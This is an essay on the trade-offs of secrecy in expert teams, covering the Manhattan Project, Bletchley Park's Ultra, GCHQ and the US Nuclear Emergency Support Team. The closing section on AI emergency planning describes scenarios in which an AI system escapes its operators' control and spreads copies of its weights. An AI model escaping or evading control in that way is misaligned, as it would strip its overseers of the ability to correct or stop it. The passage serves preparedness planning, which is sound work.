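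Oppenheimer's open discussions, which Groves could have blamed, probably let both men learn more than they otherwise would have. But Fuchs himself worked on the theory of implosion. Tighter compartments would have kept him from learning about other parts of the bomb, while leaving him with some of the knowledge that Soviet designers most needed.

The security checks also raised suspicions about the wrong people. The Navy refused to clear Compton because he had signed some political petitions, and Bush overruled it. Army intelligence described Fermi as "undoubtedly a Fascist" and Szilard as very pro-German, and advised against employing either on secret work. The New York Review of Books points out that both judgements were false. In 1943 a counterintelligence officer reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the Communist Party, and Groves ordered his clearance anyway. According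 to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, Groves recalled that "speed of accomplishment was paramount" in such decisions. Groves was right to clear Oppenheimer. The project's leaders could ignore bad security advice because they knew many of the scientists personally, but this did not help them identify Fuchs or Hall as spies.

### Whether a test could ignite the atmosphere

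The physicists also had to judge a risk to people who had never heard of the project. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that in 1942 Edward Teller calculated that a fission bomb might set off runaway fusion in the air. He took the problem to a few colleagues. Hans Bethe, a leading authority on fusion, doubted it at once, but Compton took it more seriously and reportedly told Oppenheimer that work on the bomb should stop if there was even a slight chance of this happening. Bethe recalled in 1991 that Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, whose calculations settled the question.

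Air is mostly nitrogen. Nitrogen nuclei repel one another because they are positively charged, but in extremely hot gas they can collide hard enough to react and release energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring air to the same temperature, the reaction would spread. For this to happen, the reactions must add energy faster than the hot air loses it. The air loses energy because electrons give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei, and most of this radiation escapes through the transparent air around. The safety factor is the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of gain. If it stays above one at every temperature, the reaction dies out.

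Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret report, LA-602, in August 1946. They chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They supposed that nitrogen nuclei reacted about as readily as their size allowed, that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most energy available, and that all of it stayed where the nuclei reacted. Energy losses still exceeded energy gains. The ratio of losses to gains, or safety factor, fell as the air grew hotter, to about 1.6 at just over 10 million electronvolts, which is more than a hundred billion degrees. But to heat a large enough ball of air to that temperature, a bomb would have had to burn about 1.5 million kilograms of fissile material with perfect efficiency. Radiation escaping from so large a ball would also take more energy from the electrons, making a chain reaction even harder.

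The three physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but added that their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support, and that more work was highly desirable. They wrote this a year after the first test, Trinity, which took place on 16 July 1945. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, probably with similar reasoning.

By the time of the Trinity test, the physicists considered it settled whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* describes Fermi jokingly taking bets on whether the test would wipe out life on Earth. When the flash lasted longer than Conant expected, he briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited.

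Scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory confirmed the insiders' conclusion in a paper published in 1979. Secrecy did little harm to the calculation because the project had already hired most of the people who could do it. But everyone who checked the answer at the time was also helping to build the bomb. Robert Serber, another of the physicists, later complained that Compton had let the question get into a document that went to Washington, and that officials kept asking about it. There is no sign that anyone in Washington commissioned a review by people with no stake in the project.

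Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, raised a similar objection in 1946, before a planned underwater test. He worried that the explosion might set off fusion in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider. He was wrong about the sea, but he had a fair point about who should decide, since the scientists were accepting a risk on behalf of people who could not object.

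### After the German threat ended

Many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. Germany had mostly given up on building one by 1942, largely for practical reasons, but the Allies did not know this until late 1944. That was when Alsos, a mission that followed the Allied armies through Europe to look for German atomic research, found papers in Strasbourg showing that German physicists were far from building a weapon.

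The American work continued because Groves and his superiors were still at war with Japan, and the threat of a German bomb had never been the only reason to build one. The MAUD Committee had written in 1941 that the effort would be worthwhile even if the war ended before a bomb was ready, because no nation would want to be without such a decisive weapon. Two weeks before Germany surrendered, Groves (1945) said in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the bomb should help win the war more quickly, and that the United States would be much safer if it kept its lead afterwards.

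The change in circumstances might still have prompted a new decision about whether to continue. Officials normally have to justify a weapons programme to a legislature every year, but almost nobody in Congress knew what this one was for. The people who knew its purpose were mostly those who had promised to deliver the weapon.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British mission, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb. He is the only scientist known to have left for that reason. Rotblat later wrote that the head of the mission, James Chadwick, asked him to give a different explanation, so he told colleagues he was worried about his wife in Poland. They therefore never heard his real reason, which might have persuaded some of them to leave too.

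Some scientists had meanwhile begun to fear what would come after the war. In *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, Nina Byers (2002) dates the start of this shift to 1943, when the war turned in the Allies' favour. In July 1944 Bohr argued in a secret memorandum that continued secrecy was a mistake and that the world would need openness to avoid an arms race. He met both Roosevelt and Churchill but failed to persuade either of them.

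In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, under James Franck, sent the War Department what became known as the Franck Report. They argued that the United States could not keep the basic knowledge to itself for long and that a surprise attack on Japan would make later agreement on controlling the weapon much harder. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to other nations first, in a desert or on a barren island. The proposal did reach people able to judge it on its merits. A panel of four physicists, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Lawrence, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and Stimson's advisers stood by their recommendation to use the bomb without warning.

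In July, Szilard and about seventy colleagues petitioned Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the terms of surrender and had refused them. To stay within the rules, Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, who passed it to Groves. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves did not send it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant filed it as "Secret", and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

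Truman might well have ignored the petition. The signatories knew little about the war with Japan, partly because secrecy also kept military intelligence from them. Some colleagues disagreed with them too. Teller wrote to Szilard that he himself had no right to decide how the military should use the weapon, and that using it in combat might even help to convince people that the next war would be fatal. He felt entitled to pursue only the lifting of secrecy, at least on the broad issues. Whatever Truman would have made of the petition, the man who ran the project controlled its critics' only authorised route to the president.

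### The case for secrecy and the Smyth Report

There is a serious case that the wartime secrecy was justified. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the project's leaders wanted to prevent Germany from speeding up its work, reduce the risk of spying and sabotage, and take the enemy by surprise. They had good reason to fear a German bomb until the end of 1944. Groves could not have known that Germany had largely dropped its programme, and publishing the project's findings might have revived it. The secrecy also achieved surprise, since Japan's leaders had no warning of the bomb that struck Hiroshima.

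These reasons support hiding the designs and the purpose of the plants from enemies, but they are much weaker reasons for keeping the vice-president ignorant or letting Groves handle petitions against his own project. A few more officials could have known without Germany learning anything. Each would have added some risk of a leak, but Groves had already accepted a larger risk by letting hundreds of scientists talk freely at Los Alamos.

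The government gave the public an account of the project once the bomb was no longer secret. Groves's office had asked the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth to write a technical and administrative history, and on 2 August 1945 officials met in Stimson's office to debate whether to release it. British representatives, whose agreement the Americans needed, strongly resisted. Truman approved its release after the bombing of Nagasaki, and the government published it on 12 August. The Smyth Report covered the chain reaction, the production of plutonium, the methods of separating uranium and the project's administration, but left out much of what a rival would need to build a bomb. Smyth wrote in the preface that citizens bear the ultimate responsibility for national policy and need information to exercise it wisely.

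Few governments have disclosed so much about a secret weapon so soon. Americans could now debate nuclear policy with some knowledge of the facts. In November, a committee of scientists drew up rules for releasing more information, on the principle that some of it was more dangerous than the rest. But the report came too late to inform the decisions to build and drop the bomb.

Groves's methods of secrecy also outlasted the war. According to Aftergood, the Manhattan Project pioneered or refined the compartmentation, hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress that later secret programmes adopted. Edmondson cites the journalist Tim Weiner's view that the "expediting production" money of 1944 was the first "black budget". Officials hid many more activities in the same way during the Cold War.

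## Codebreaking at Bletchley Park and its long secrecy

During the Second World War, British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, a country house north-west of London, secretly read German radio messages. They had a stronger case for secrecy than anyone at Los Alamos, because the enemy could make their work useless by replacing a broken cipher, whereas a bomb would still explode if the enemy knew about it. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley from 1939 to 1946 and later wrote the official history of British wartime intelligence, argued in *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1993) that any confirmation of their suspicions would have led the Germans to take "not easy but not impossible" steps to make their ciphers safe.

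### From a few mathematicians to 7,000 staff

Most of the German messages were enciphered on Enigma, an electrical machine. When an operator pressed a key, current ran through a set of wired rotors and lit up a different letter. The rotors turned as he typed, so the same letter came out differently each time. To read the message, the receiver needed a machine with the same settings, called the key, which usually changed every day. The Germans expected to lose some machines in battle and relied on the key to protect their messages. At one point they were using about fifty Enigma ciphers, each with its own key.

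Polish mathematicians had worked out the wiring of the German Enigma cipher machine in the 1930s and gave the British a copy of the machine in August 1939. Bletchley then had about 120 staff. The codebreakers found the first solutions by hand, using mistakes by German operators. To work faster, Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman designed the bombe, a machine that searched for the key. It needed a "crib", a guess at the German words behind a stretch of cipher text, and it looked for Enigma settings that could have turned those words into the cipher text.

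The German navy's Enigma was the hardest to break. Its operators chose three rotors from eight, which gave 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 possible rotor orders, compared with 60 for the army and air force. In *Captured Kriegsmarine Enigma Documents at Bletchley Park*, Erskine (2008) calculated that one bombe would have needed almost seven days to test all 336. In June 1941 Bletchley had five bombes, and the naval team could generally use only one. Turing invented a statistical method that cut the number of orders to test to between three and sixty.

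In October 1941 several codebreakers went over their superiors' heads and wrote to Winston Churchill asking for more staff. He ordered that they be given the staff. Szilard would lack such a direct route to the head of government in 1945. By early 1944 Bletchley employed about 7,000 people, many of whom passed on the results. It also had Colossus, the first operational electronic computer, for breaking the cipher, more complex than Enigma, used between Berlin and its army commanders. At the peak, Bletchley decrypted 90,000 Enigma and high-command messages a month.

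### Rules for using a decrypt

The British called this intelligence Ultra. F. W. Winterbotham of the Secret Intelligence Service set up Special Liaison Units at field commanders' headquarters to deliver it and control who saw it. Churchill called it "Boniface". According to a history published by the U.S. Department of Defense, he hoped that an enemy who came across the name would imagine a master spy.

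Commanders also had to hide the source when they acted. In the Mediterranean, they learned from Ultra which supply ships were sailing to Rommel's army in North Africa. Before they attacked a ship, an aircraft or submarine had to sight it, apparently by chance, and send a radio report that the enemy could intercept. Hinsley said that the Germans and Italians therefore thought the British had 400 submarines, when they had 25, and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, when they had three aircraft there.

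This trick did not work in the Atlantic, where the British used Ultra mainly to steer convoys away from German submarines, the U-boats. The Germans could see that they were finding fewer convoys even though they had more U-boats. The British instructed their airmen, if captured, to tell German interrogators about a miraculous radar that could detect a submerged U-boat from hundreds of miles away. When the Germans held an inquiry, their cipher experts insisted that Enigma was safe, and the investigators blamed the radar.

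The Soviet Union was an ally, but the British did not trust it with the secret. They sent Moscow summaries of Ultra and attributed them to disaffected German officers. Churchill wanted to send more, and the officials in charge of Ultra resisted, partly because they knew the Germans were reading Soviet ciphers. Meanwhile, the British kept the secret from Germany, but a Soviet agent inside Bletchley was passing actual decrypts to the Soviet embassy in London.

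### The blackout of 1942

From March through June 1941, U-boats sank about 282,000 tons of shipping a month. That June, keys that the Royal Navy had seized from German weather ships enabled Bletchley to read the main naval cipher without delay. Hinsley (1992) put the monthly average for the second half of the year at 120,000 tons.

Weather reports supplied many of the cribs. A U-boat crew shortened its report with a codebook, enciphered the result on Enigma and radioed it to shore. The Germans then broadcast the same data in a separate weather cipher, which Bletchley could read. With a captured copy of the codebook, the codebreakers could turn the broadcast back into the exact text the crew had typed into Enigma.

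The U-boats' poor results made their commander, Admiral Karl Dönitz, suspicious. German intelligence reassured him that nobody could break Enigma, but according to the website Cipher Machines and Cryptology he insisted on better security. On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats switched to an Enigma with a fourth rotor and a separate key, which Bletchley called Shark. A new weather codebook had come into use twelve days earlier. The codebreakers had already worked out the fourth rotor's wiring, but without the new codebook they had no cribs, and more than ten months passed before they could read Shark.

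Bletchley was able to read Shark again because of a German shortcut. The fourth rotor had 26 positions, so it should have made each search 26 times longer. Erskine's *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)* gives the example of a search that took 17 hours with three rotors and would have taken 442 hours, or about 18 days, with four. But in one position the new machine behaved exactly like the old one, and the Germans used that position for weather reports. On 30 October 1942 British sailors boarded a sinking submarine, U-559, near Port Said and brought out the new codebook. Bletchley broke Shark on 13 December.

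The codebreaking blackout was not the only cause of the shipping losses of 1942. For much of the year most of the U-boats were off the American coast, where the U.S. Naval Institute describes one captain sinking ships against a brightly lit shore in January, before the blackout had begun. The blackout's effect is clearer in the autumn, when the U-boats returned to the convoy routes and losses there rose steeply. Erskine estimates that after Shark was broken, the decrypts probably helped to save between 500,000 and 750,000 tons of shipping in December and January alone.

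The blackout is the best evidence that secrecy mattered. Dönitz had only a suspicion, and his own experts had told him to dismiss it, but the changes he got still shut the British out for most of a year. With proof, the Germans would surely have done more. Using all 26 positions for every message would have been an obvious first step.

Two of the men who boarded U-559, Anthony Fasson and Colin Grazier, drowned when they went back for more equipment, almost certainly the Enigma machine itself. Bletchley did not need the machine, but an Admiralty order had told crews to make every effort to capture one, and Erskine could not find out why. Secrecy may have played a part, since nobody could tell ordinary sailors how much the codebreakers already knew.

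### How much Ultra shortened the war

Hinsley concluded in 1993 that Ultra had shortened the war in Europe by at least two years and probably by four. He reasoned that without it Rommel would have taken Egypt in 1942, and the Allies would have needed at least another year to clear North Africa. If they had prepared to invade France instead, U-boats would have delayed the build-up of troops and supplies. Either way, he thought they could not have landed in Normandy before 1946, when they would have faced finished coastal defences and a larger German tank force.

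Each of these steps is plausible on its own, but the estimate depends on all of them, and on the Allies not finding another solution. It also leaves out the atomic bomb. When an audience member asked about this, Hinsley agreed that the Allies might well have dropped one on Germany, but he thought careful counterfactual history could not take that possibility into account. I don't think an estimate of four extra years can ignore a weapon that the Americans had ready in the summer of 1945.

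Hinsley seems to have been more cautious on other occasions. A British Academy memoir records his view that without Ultra the war would certainly have lasted one year longer, and might have lasted as much as two. Erskine gives no figure for the whole of Ultra, but he thinks the invasion would probably have been delayed until 1945 without the papers from U-559. He also describes as "over-simplistic" one estimate that 1.5 to 2 million tons of shipping were saved in late 1941. Hinsley's own figure was about 1.5 million.

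John Ferris, who wrote the authorised history of GCHQ, Bletchley's successor, is the best-known recent critic. In the BBC's *Bletchley Park’s contribution to WW2 'over-rated'* he says that Bletchley "is not the war winner that a lot of Brits think it is". He told CNN, as MyJoyOnline reported, that intelligence cannot win a war without force. He disputes the popular legend more than he disputes Hinsley, who also denied that Ultra won the war. In 1941 Bletchley decrypted the full German plan for the invasion of Crete in good time, but the defenders still lost the island. Hinsley thought Ultra mattered less at El Alamein than a British advantage of about five to one in tanks and aircraft.

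It is much easier to defend the claim that Bletchley's codebreaking shortened the war by about a year than by four. Even one year would have spared an enormous number of lives, and the secrecy was one of the sacrifices made to achieve that.

### Thirty years of silence

The British government kept Ultra secret for almost thirty years after Germany surrendered in May 1945. According to Deutsch's *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II*, the revelations began with Gustave Bertrand, a former French intelligence officer, and Winterbotham, whose book *The Ultra Secret* came out in 1974. The government began releasing the decrypts a few years later.

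Britain had some reasons to delay disclosure. Other countries still used cipher machines that might be vulnerable to the same methods, and Britain kept using an improved derivative of Enigma for some years. But these reasons weakened as the machines aged, and the Soviet Union, Britain's main postwar rival, had known since 1943 at the latest that Bletchley was reading German ciphers.

The secrecy distorted the history of the war. Those who wrote the standard accounts and memoirs either did not know about Ultra or could not mention it, so readers could not tell whether a commander had guessed well or had read the enemy's orders.

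The secrecy also hid the Colossus machines. After the war the authorities had most of them dismantled, and their engineers, led by Tommy Flowers of the Post Office, could not cite them as proof of what electronics could do. Nobody knows how much this held back British computing. Turing and Max Newman, who had led some of the codebreaking, both worked on computers after the war and took some of the knowledge with them. But other engineers had to rediscover what Flowers already knew, and for decades historians credited others with the first electronic computers.

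### GCHQ and public-key cryptography

GCHQ kept up its habit of secrecy with a very different kind of invention. In the 1960s the armed forces had trouble distributing the vast number of secret keys they needed. Everyone assumed that two people had to share a secret before they could communicate securely. James Ellis, who worked for the branch of GCHQ that protected British communications, began to doubt this after reading a wartime report from Bell Telephone. The report suggested that the recipient of a phone call could add noise to the line and then subtract it, since only he knew what the noise was. In 1970 Ellis proved that something similar was possible in principle for written messages, if the recipient took part in the encryption.

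Ellis recounts in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that he left the practical side to colleagues who were better at number theory. Clifford Cocks found a workable method in 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends out the product, which anyone can use to encrypt a message. Decrypting the message requires the two primes, which are extremely hard to recover from the product.

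Malcolm Williamson found a different scheme in January 1974 and later a simpler one. The simpler scheme lets two people create a shared key in public. Suppose they agree openly on the numbers 5 and 23. One secretly picks 6, divides 5^6 by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The other secretly picks 15, does the same calculation and sends 19. The first then raises 19 to the power 6, the second raises 8 to the power 15, and both divide by 23 to get the same remainder, 2, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper has seen 5, 23, 8 and 19. When the numbers are this small, she could find the two secret ones by trial, but when they are hundreds of digits long, she has no practical way to find them.

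Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same key exchange in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a close variant of Cocks's method in 1977. None of them knew of the British work. GCHQ did not disclose it until December 1997, and Schneier (1998) notes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that Ellis had died a few days earlier. Ellis's history of the invention, written in 1987, had also stayed secret for ten years.

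Ellis defended the general practice of secrecy. Most scientists want to publish first, he wrote, but cryptography is most valuable when potential adversaries know as little as possible about it, so cryptographers normally reveal a secret only after someone has clearly shown that keeping it brings no further benefit. This reasoning suits codebreaking but applies much less to his own invention, which he had designed to stay secure even if an eavesdropper knew the whole method except the recipient's key. GCHQ also had an interest in keeping good encryption from spreading, because it intercepted foreign messages. But after 1977 the essential methods were in print, so GCHQ's silence could no longer prevent this.

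The public probably lost little, because outsiders rediscovered the methods within a few years and they were expensive to use on early computers. Robert Hannigan, then GCHQ's director, said in a speech at MIT, "We were not instinctively keen to share with academia." In *Front doors and strong locks* (Hannigan, 2016) he also credits the technique's transforming effect to the mathematicians who worked on it, in secret and in public, and to the young internet industry. But the secret work wasn't revealed until 1997, so the industry must have built on what Diffie, Hellman and the other outsiders had published.

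### When there is no enemy to deceive

Ultra had to stay secret because the enemy could have fixed its ciphers, and would have done so had it known they were broken. Many other dangers, such as a virus or a reactor fault, don't change when people publish information about them. Most flaws in an AI model also stay the same until somebody repairs them. Criminals or rival developers may still exploit what they read, which can be a good reason for secrecy, but those who want secrecy have to make that case separately for each danger.

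Bletchley also served a small number of people. A liaison officer could hand a decrypt to the general who needed it, and the general could act on it without telling his troops why. When thousands of companies have to protect themselves, secrecy keeps the fix from most of them, so software engineers usually keep a flaw secret only for a short, planned period.

The codebreakers could also find out quickly when they were wrong, because a wrong key produced gibberish. Frank Birch, the head of the naval section, was so confident in his staff's guesses at German text, known as cribs, that he thought Turing was wasting them, but the section's "certain cribs" became a standing joke among the cryptanalysts. A secret team that wrongly judges an AI system to be safe may not find out until the system does harm, so it needs outside critics more than Bletchley did.

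## The United States nuclear emergency team (NEST)

The Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST), renamed the Nuclear Emergency Support Team in 2002, is the closest standing example of a secret expert team for a technological catastrophe. Since the mid-1970s, its scientists have stood ready to find and disable a nuclear bomb hidden in a city. As far as the public knows, they have never encountered one, so unlike Bletchley's codebreakers, they have had little chance to find out whether their methods work.

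### The Boston letter

In May 1974 the FBI received a letter that demanded $200,000 and threatened to explode a nuclear bomb somewhere in Boston. Richelson (2009), in *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996*, describes how William Chambers, a Los Alamos physicist, had to put together a search party in a hurry. According to the Los Angeles Times (1997), the luggage and vital equipment ended up in one city and the staff in another. Nobody came to collect the fake banknotes that the FBI had left, so the crisis faded before the searchers could reach Boston.

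US intelligence agencies had studied the possibility of a smuggled bomb since 1951, long before the letter. *Defusing Armageddon* (Wilkening, 2009), a review of Richelson's book of the same name, traces the team to concern about a covert Soviet or Chinese attack. But the confusion over Boston convinced senior officials that they needed a permanent team. In November 1974 General Ernest Graves of the Atomic Energy Commission told the commission's Nevada office to take charge of searching for lost or stolen weapons and responding to bomb threats and threats to scatter radioactive material.

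At first the government hid the team's existence, and the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Unit* reported that Congress did not learn of it for three years. In 1977 officials decided that NEST would have to work with local police and politicians in a crisis, and could hardly do so if they had never heard of it, so they quietly announced the team in a press fact sheet. The government still normally protects the members' identities, as the National Nuclear Security Administration explained when it recommended removing names from an old exercise report.

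### Judging a threat and searching a city

Most NEST members have other jobs designing weapons, running diagnostic equipment or working on radiation safety at Los Alamos, Livermore, Sandia and the laboratories' contractors, and they agree to deploy in an emergency. By 1996 NEST could send up to 600 people and more than 150 tons of equipment. Time's *Nuclear Ninjas*, an inside account from that year, describes a team leader who slept with a beeper on his nightstand. It also describes 17 scientists at Los Alamos who built improvised devices so the team could learn to take them apart.

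A threat usually arrives as a letter, and the team must first decide whether to believe it. The Black Vault's *Using Stylistic Analysis to Assess Threat Messages, October 1985* lists this among the hardest problems. Specialists at Livermore compare the letter with a computer archive of everything in print about making nuclear weapons, including passages from spy novels, to see whether the writer understands the subject or has copied it. Others study the writer's language and behaviour for signs of who he is and whether he means it. They often conclude that the team does not need to deploy.

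If the threat looks genuine, the searchers divide the city into a grid. Aircraft photograph it, and helicopters can carry radiation detectors, but a nuclear weapon gives off little radiation and is nearly impossible to find from above a dense city. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so a detector twenty metres from a source receives one four-hundredth of what it would at one metre, and walls reduce that further. Most of the search therefore happens on the ground. Rented vans with detectors in the back cover highways and parking lots, and up to a hundred pairs of people on foot cover narrow streets and buildings. In one exercise, eleven searchers had to check a hotel with 2,052 rooms. Time describes a pair of them walking the corridors in shorts and T-shirts, with a detector in a suitcase.

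They dress like this because a terrorist who notices a search may move the bomb or set it off. Secrecy about a deployment therefore has a clear purpose, as it did when Allied aircraft had to "discover" a convoy. It may also discourage hoaxers, who would otherwise learn that a letter can bring hundreds of scientists to town. These reasons are much weaker once the search has ended.

### A hundred threats and no bomb

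Richelson counts more than 100 threats and incidents that NEST evaluated between 1974 and 1996, of which only a dozen required a deployment. Time reports 110 evaluations and about 30 mobilisations. The two sources probably counted different things, since a team can assemble, or prepare to, without travelling to the scene.

Nearly all the threats were hoaxes. In 1975 someone who signed himself "Fision" claimed to have hidden a 20-kiloton bomb on the property of the Union Oil Company in Los Angeles. NEST searched and found nothing, and he went to prison. In 1998 NEST's leaders judged a tip about a bomb on a train in South Dakota credible, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Got a nuclear crisis?* reports that it was also a hoax. One extortionist did have nuclear material, though it was not enriched enough to make a bomb. In 1979 an employee stole about 150 pounds of low-enriched uranium from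 a General Electric plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, and threatened to send samples to newspapers.

The team has also searched for real radioactive material. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite crashed in northern Canada in January 1978, NEST helped search for the debris. Reed, writing for the American Physical Society, says it lay along a 600-kilometre path. The search let the team practise using its detectors in hard conditions, but nobody had hidden the debris or was guarding it.

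This record shows that NEST can assess threats and deploy people. The only public evidence of how well the team would find or disable a concealed weapon comes from exercises.

### Mighty Derringer

The best documented of these is Mighty Derringer, held in December 1986. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, collected more than sixty papers on it in *Mighty Derringer* (2012). They cover everything from the planning to the complaints afterwards.

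In the scenario, terrorists had stolen two nuclear devices. One was in "Montrev", a thinly disguised Mexico set up on the Nevada Test Site. The army's Delta Force seized it and specialists disabled it. The other was on its way to the United States. The players thought it might be headed for Pittsburgh before they worked out that the target was Indianapolis. In the script, they would make this one safe too, but the controllers changed their minds and simulated an explosion. The blast, of about one kiloton, devastated twenty square blocks of the city, according to the federal disaster agency's *Report on Montrev Indianapolis Terrorist Situation No 3* (FEMA, 1986).

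Many reviewers liked the exercise, and one called it the most realistic that NEST had ever run. But Duncan (1987), a manager at the Nevada Test Site, warned in *Mighty Derringer Report* that it was unclear who would be in command once soldiers had reached the bomb. Everyone agreed that the FBI or the military was in charge during the fighting and that only one person could be in charge afterwards, but the Energy and Defense departments had no formal policy on who that was. Two technical organisations might therefore give an FBI agent or a diplomat separate and complicated advice about how to disarm the same device. The senior officials at the exercise settled the matter between themselves, but Duncan thought it unwise to rely on that in a real emergency and asked for a written agreement.

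He also found that information was out of date soon after each meeting, and that two organisations often worked on the same problem at the same time and got different results. NEST had only one full set of equipment for examining a bomb, so a truck accident on the way could have left the team badly handicapped. He wanted a second set, stored in another building and never carried on the same vehicle as the first.

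Judgement also suffered. A Navy bomb-disposal specialist wrote that people were too ready to believe inconclusive intelligence. William Nelson of Livermore complained that the players acted before anyone had established whether the threat was credible. In *Mighty Derringer Critique*, Jessen (1986) thought the new command structure worked far better than most people had expected, but was furious that officials had moved the command post to a safe location without telling the NEST staff.

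Several reviewers doubted how much an exercise like this could prove. When players in "Montrev" discovered they had forgotten some equipment, they fetched it from 65 miles away, but on a real foreign mission it might have been thousands of miles away. Walter Nervik of Livermore noted that mistakes carried no penalty, and worried that people would treat exercises as a game. The state and local officials were too polite, and one contractor thought the real governor and mayor would have had far more influence on events.

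Secrecy was also poor. Players wore clothes with their organisations' logos and talked loosely in hotels and bars. In "Montrev", the American commander tried to get a promise that nobody would mention NEST. Jack Campbell, who handled public information for the controllers, pointed out that the Americans had already revealed so much that only a very naive reporter could have missed it.

### Mirage Gold

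In October 1994, about 850 people took part in Mirage Gold, an exercise in New Orleans. In the scenario, a group called the Patriots of National Unity had hidden nuclear devices in the city. Scientists carried detectors concealed in briefcases through the French Quarter. Time reported that after three days they found a simulated weapon on a nearby naval base.

The official report on the exercise was positive, but Rear Admiral Charles Beers, the senior Energy Department official directly responsible for NEST, did not believe it. In a January 1995 memo, he questioned the integrity and credibility of both the exercise and the team's leadership and asked for a full review. In July of that year, a panel led by Duane Sewell, a former Livermore official, reported on almost every aspect of the team, from its readiness to deploy to its budget. According to Richelson, exercises in the late 1990s reflected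 changes made after Mirage Gold.

Finding a dummy weapon in three days is an achievement, but a terrorist might not allow that much time. If Beers was right about the exercise's integrity, the result may also overstate the team's ability. His memo is still the best sign that NEST could be corrected, because the man with authority over the team did not believe good news about it.

### Whether to warn the city

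Mighty Derringer was planned on the assumption that the press would find out. In the script, a television station received the terrorists' videotape, and its news director agreed not to broadcast it. The station's manager then asked the FBI whether his employees' families should leave the city and when the public would be told.

Officials can give good reasons for not warning the public about a nuclear threat. Almost every threat so far has been a hoax, so warning people each time would have caused needless evacuations, and people have accidents when they flee. After a few false alarms, many would ignore the warnings. A warning might also prompt terrorists to set off the bomb before searchers reach it, while the roads are full of people with no shelter.

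On the other side, residents bear a risk they have no say in. They could leave, keep their children at home or go down to a basement, but only if somebody tells them. Silence also tends to protect people unequally, as the station manager's question suggests, because those who know the secret can get their own families out. When the news leaks, residents who hear it as rumour have even less reason to trust official instructions.

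Suppose that warning the public would save L lives if the bomb is real and cause C accidental deaths whether or not it is. A warning then saves lives on average if the chance that the bomb is real is greater than C divided by L. With invented figures of 20 deaths in an evacuation and 20,000 lives saved, officials should warn people if the chance is above one in a thousand. The record of hoaxes cannot rule out a chance that small. Even if one threat in forty were real, 110 threats in a row would all be hoaxes about 6 per cent of the time.

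But L falls if people ignore the warning, if there is no time to leave, or if the warning leads someone to set off the bomb. The case for silence is therefore strongest in the first hours, when the searchers may still find the device and officials know little about it. It weakens as the deadline approaches and the threat looks more credible. Officials could meanwhile tell the governor and mayor, who would have to run any evacuation.

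Whoever gives the warning also has to describe the danger properly. Richard Smale, a Los Alamos radiation specialist, complained that briefings in Indianapolis dwelt on a full nuclear explosion and neglected a mishap that sounds more likely, in which a bomb's ordinary explosives go off and scatter plutonium. Residents might need quite different advice in that case. He added that many state and local officials "think we do these things with mirrors", and suggested showing them how the scientists worked.

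### Who can check the team

NEST is more accountable than most of the secret teams of the Second World War, mainly because people outside it know it exists. It belongs to the Department of Energy, which Congress funds. An unclassified department order from 1991 sets out how officials call on the team, what it does when it arrives, how it informs the public and who is responsible for each step. In 1996 the department was spending $70 million a year on nuclear emergencies. The FBI leads the response to a domestic incident, so the scientists do not decide alone.

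The exercises matter just as much, because they leave a written record of mistakes. But most of the reviewers were players or controllers, and they wrote for one another. The Mighty Derringer papers became public only after about 25 years, with many passages blacked out. Beers's memo and the Sewell report also became public through a Freedom of Information Act request.

The team grew more secretive after the September 2001 attacks. Some of its work is easy to defend, such as the sweep of the Indianapolis football stadium before the 2012 Super Bowl. Richelson also describes radiation surveillance of selected Muslim sites. People could not object to monitoring they did not know about, and the 1991 order did not help them, although it listed responsibilities carefully.

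### Plans for an AI emergency team

In 2025 and 2026 several groups published plans for an AI emergency, usually one in which a system escapes its operators' control. An earlier proposal, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), borrowed openly from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, recommends, among other measures, better protection for model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

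The United States has less in place for AI emergencies. The Future Society's *AI Security Policy* says laws in California, New York and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents, but no federal plan governs what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. The federal AI task force of October 2026 is too new to have a record. RAND has run exercises called "Day After AGI", in which participants play the president's senior security advisers in an AI crisis. These test how leaders would decide, whereas NEST's exercises also test whether technicians can do the job.

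An AI counterpart to NEST would search for copies of a model and the computers running them. Weights give off nothing like radiation, so investigators would have to look for indirect signs, such as unexplained computing work, odd network traffic, stolen passwords or payments for rented servers. Once they found a copy, they could disconnect the machines, cut the power, cancel the passwords and seize the hardware. They still could not be sure it was the last copy, whereas a bomb can be in only one place and is no longer a threat once NEST's specialists disable it.

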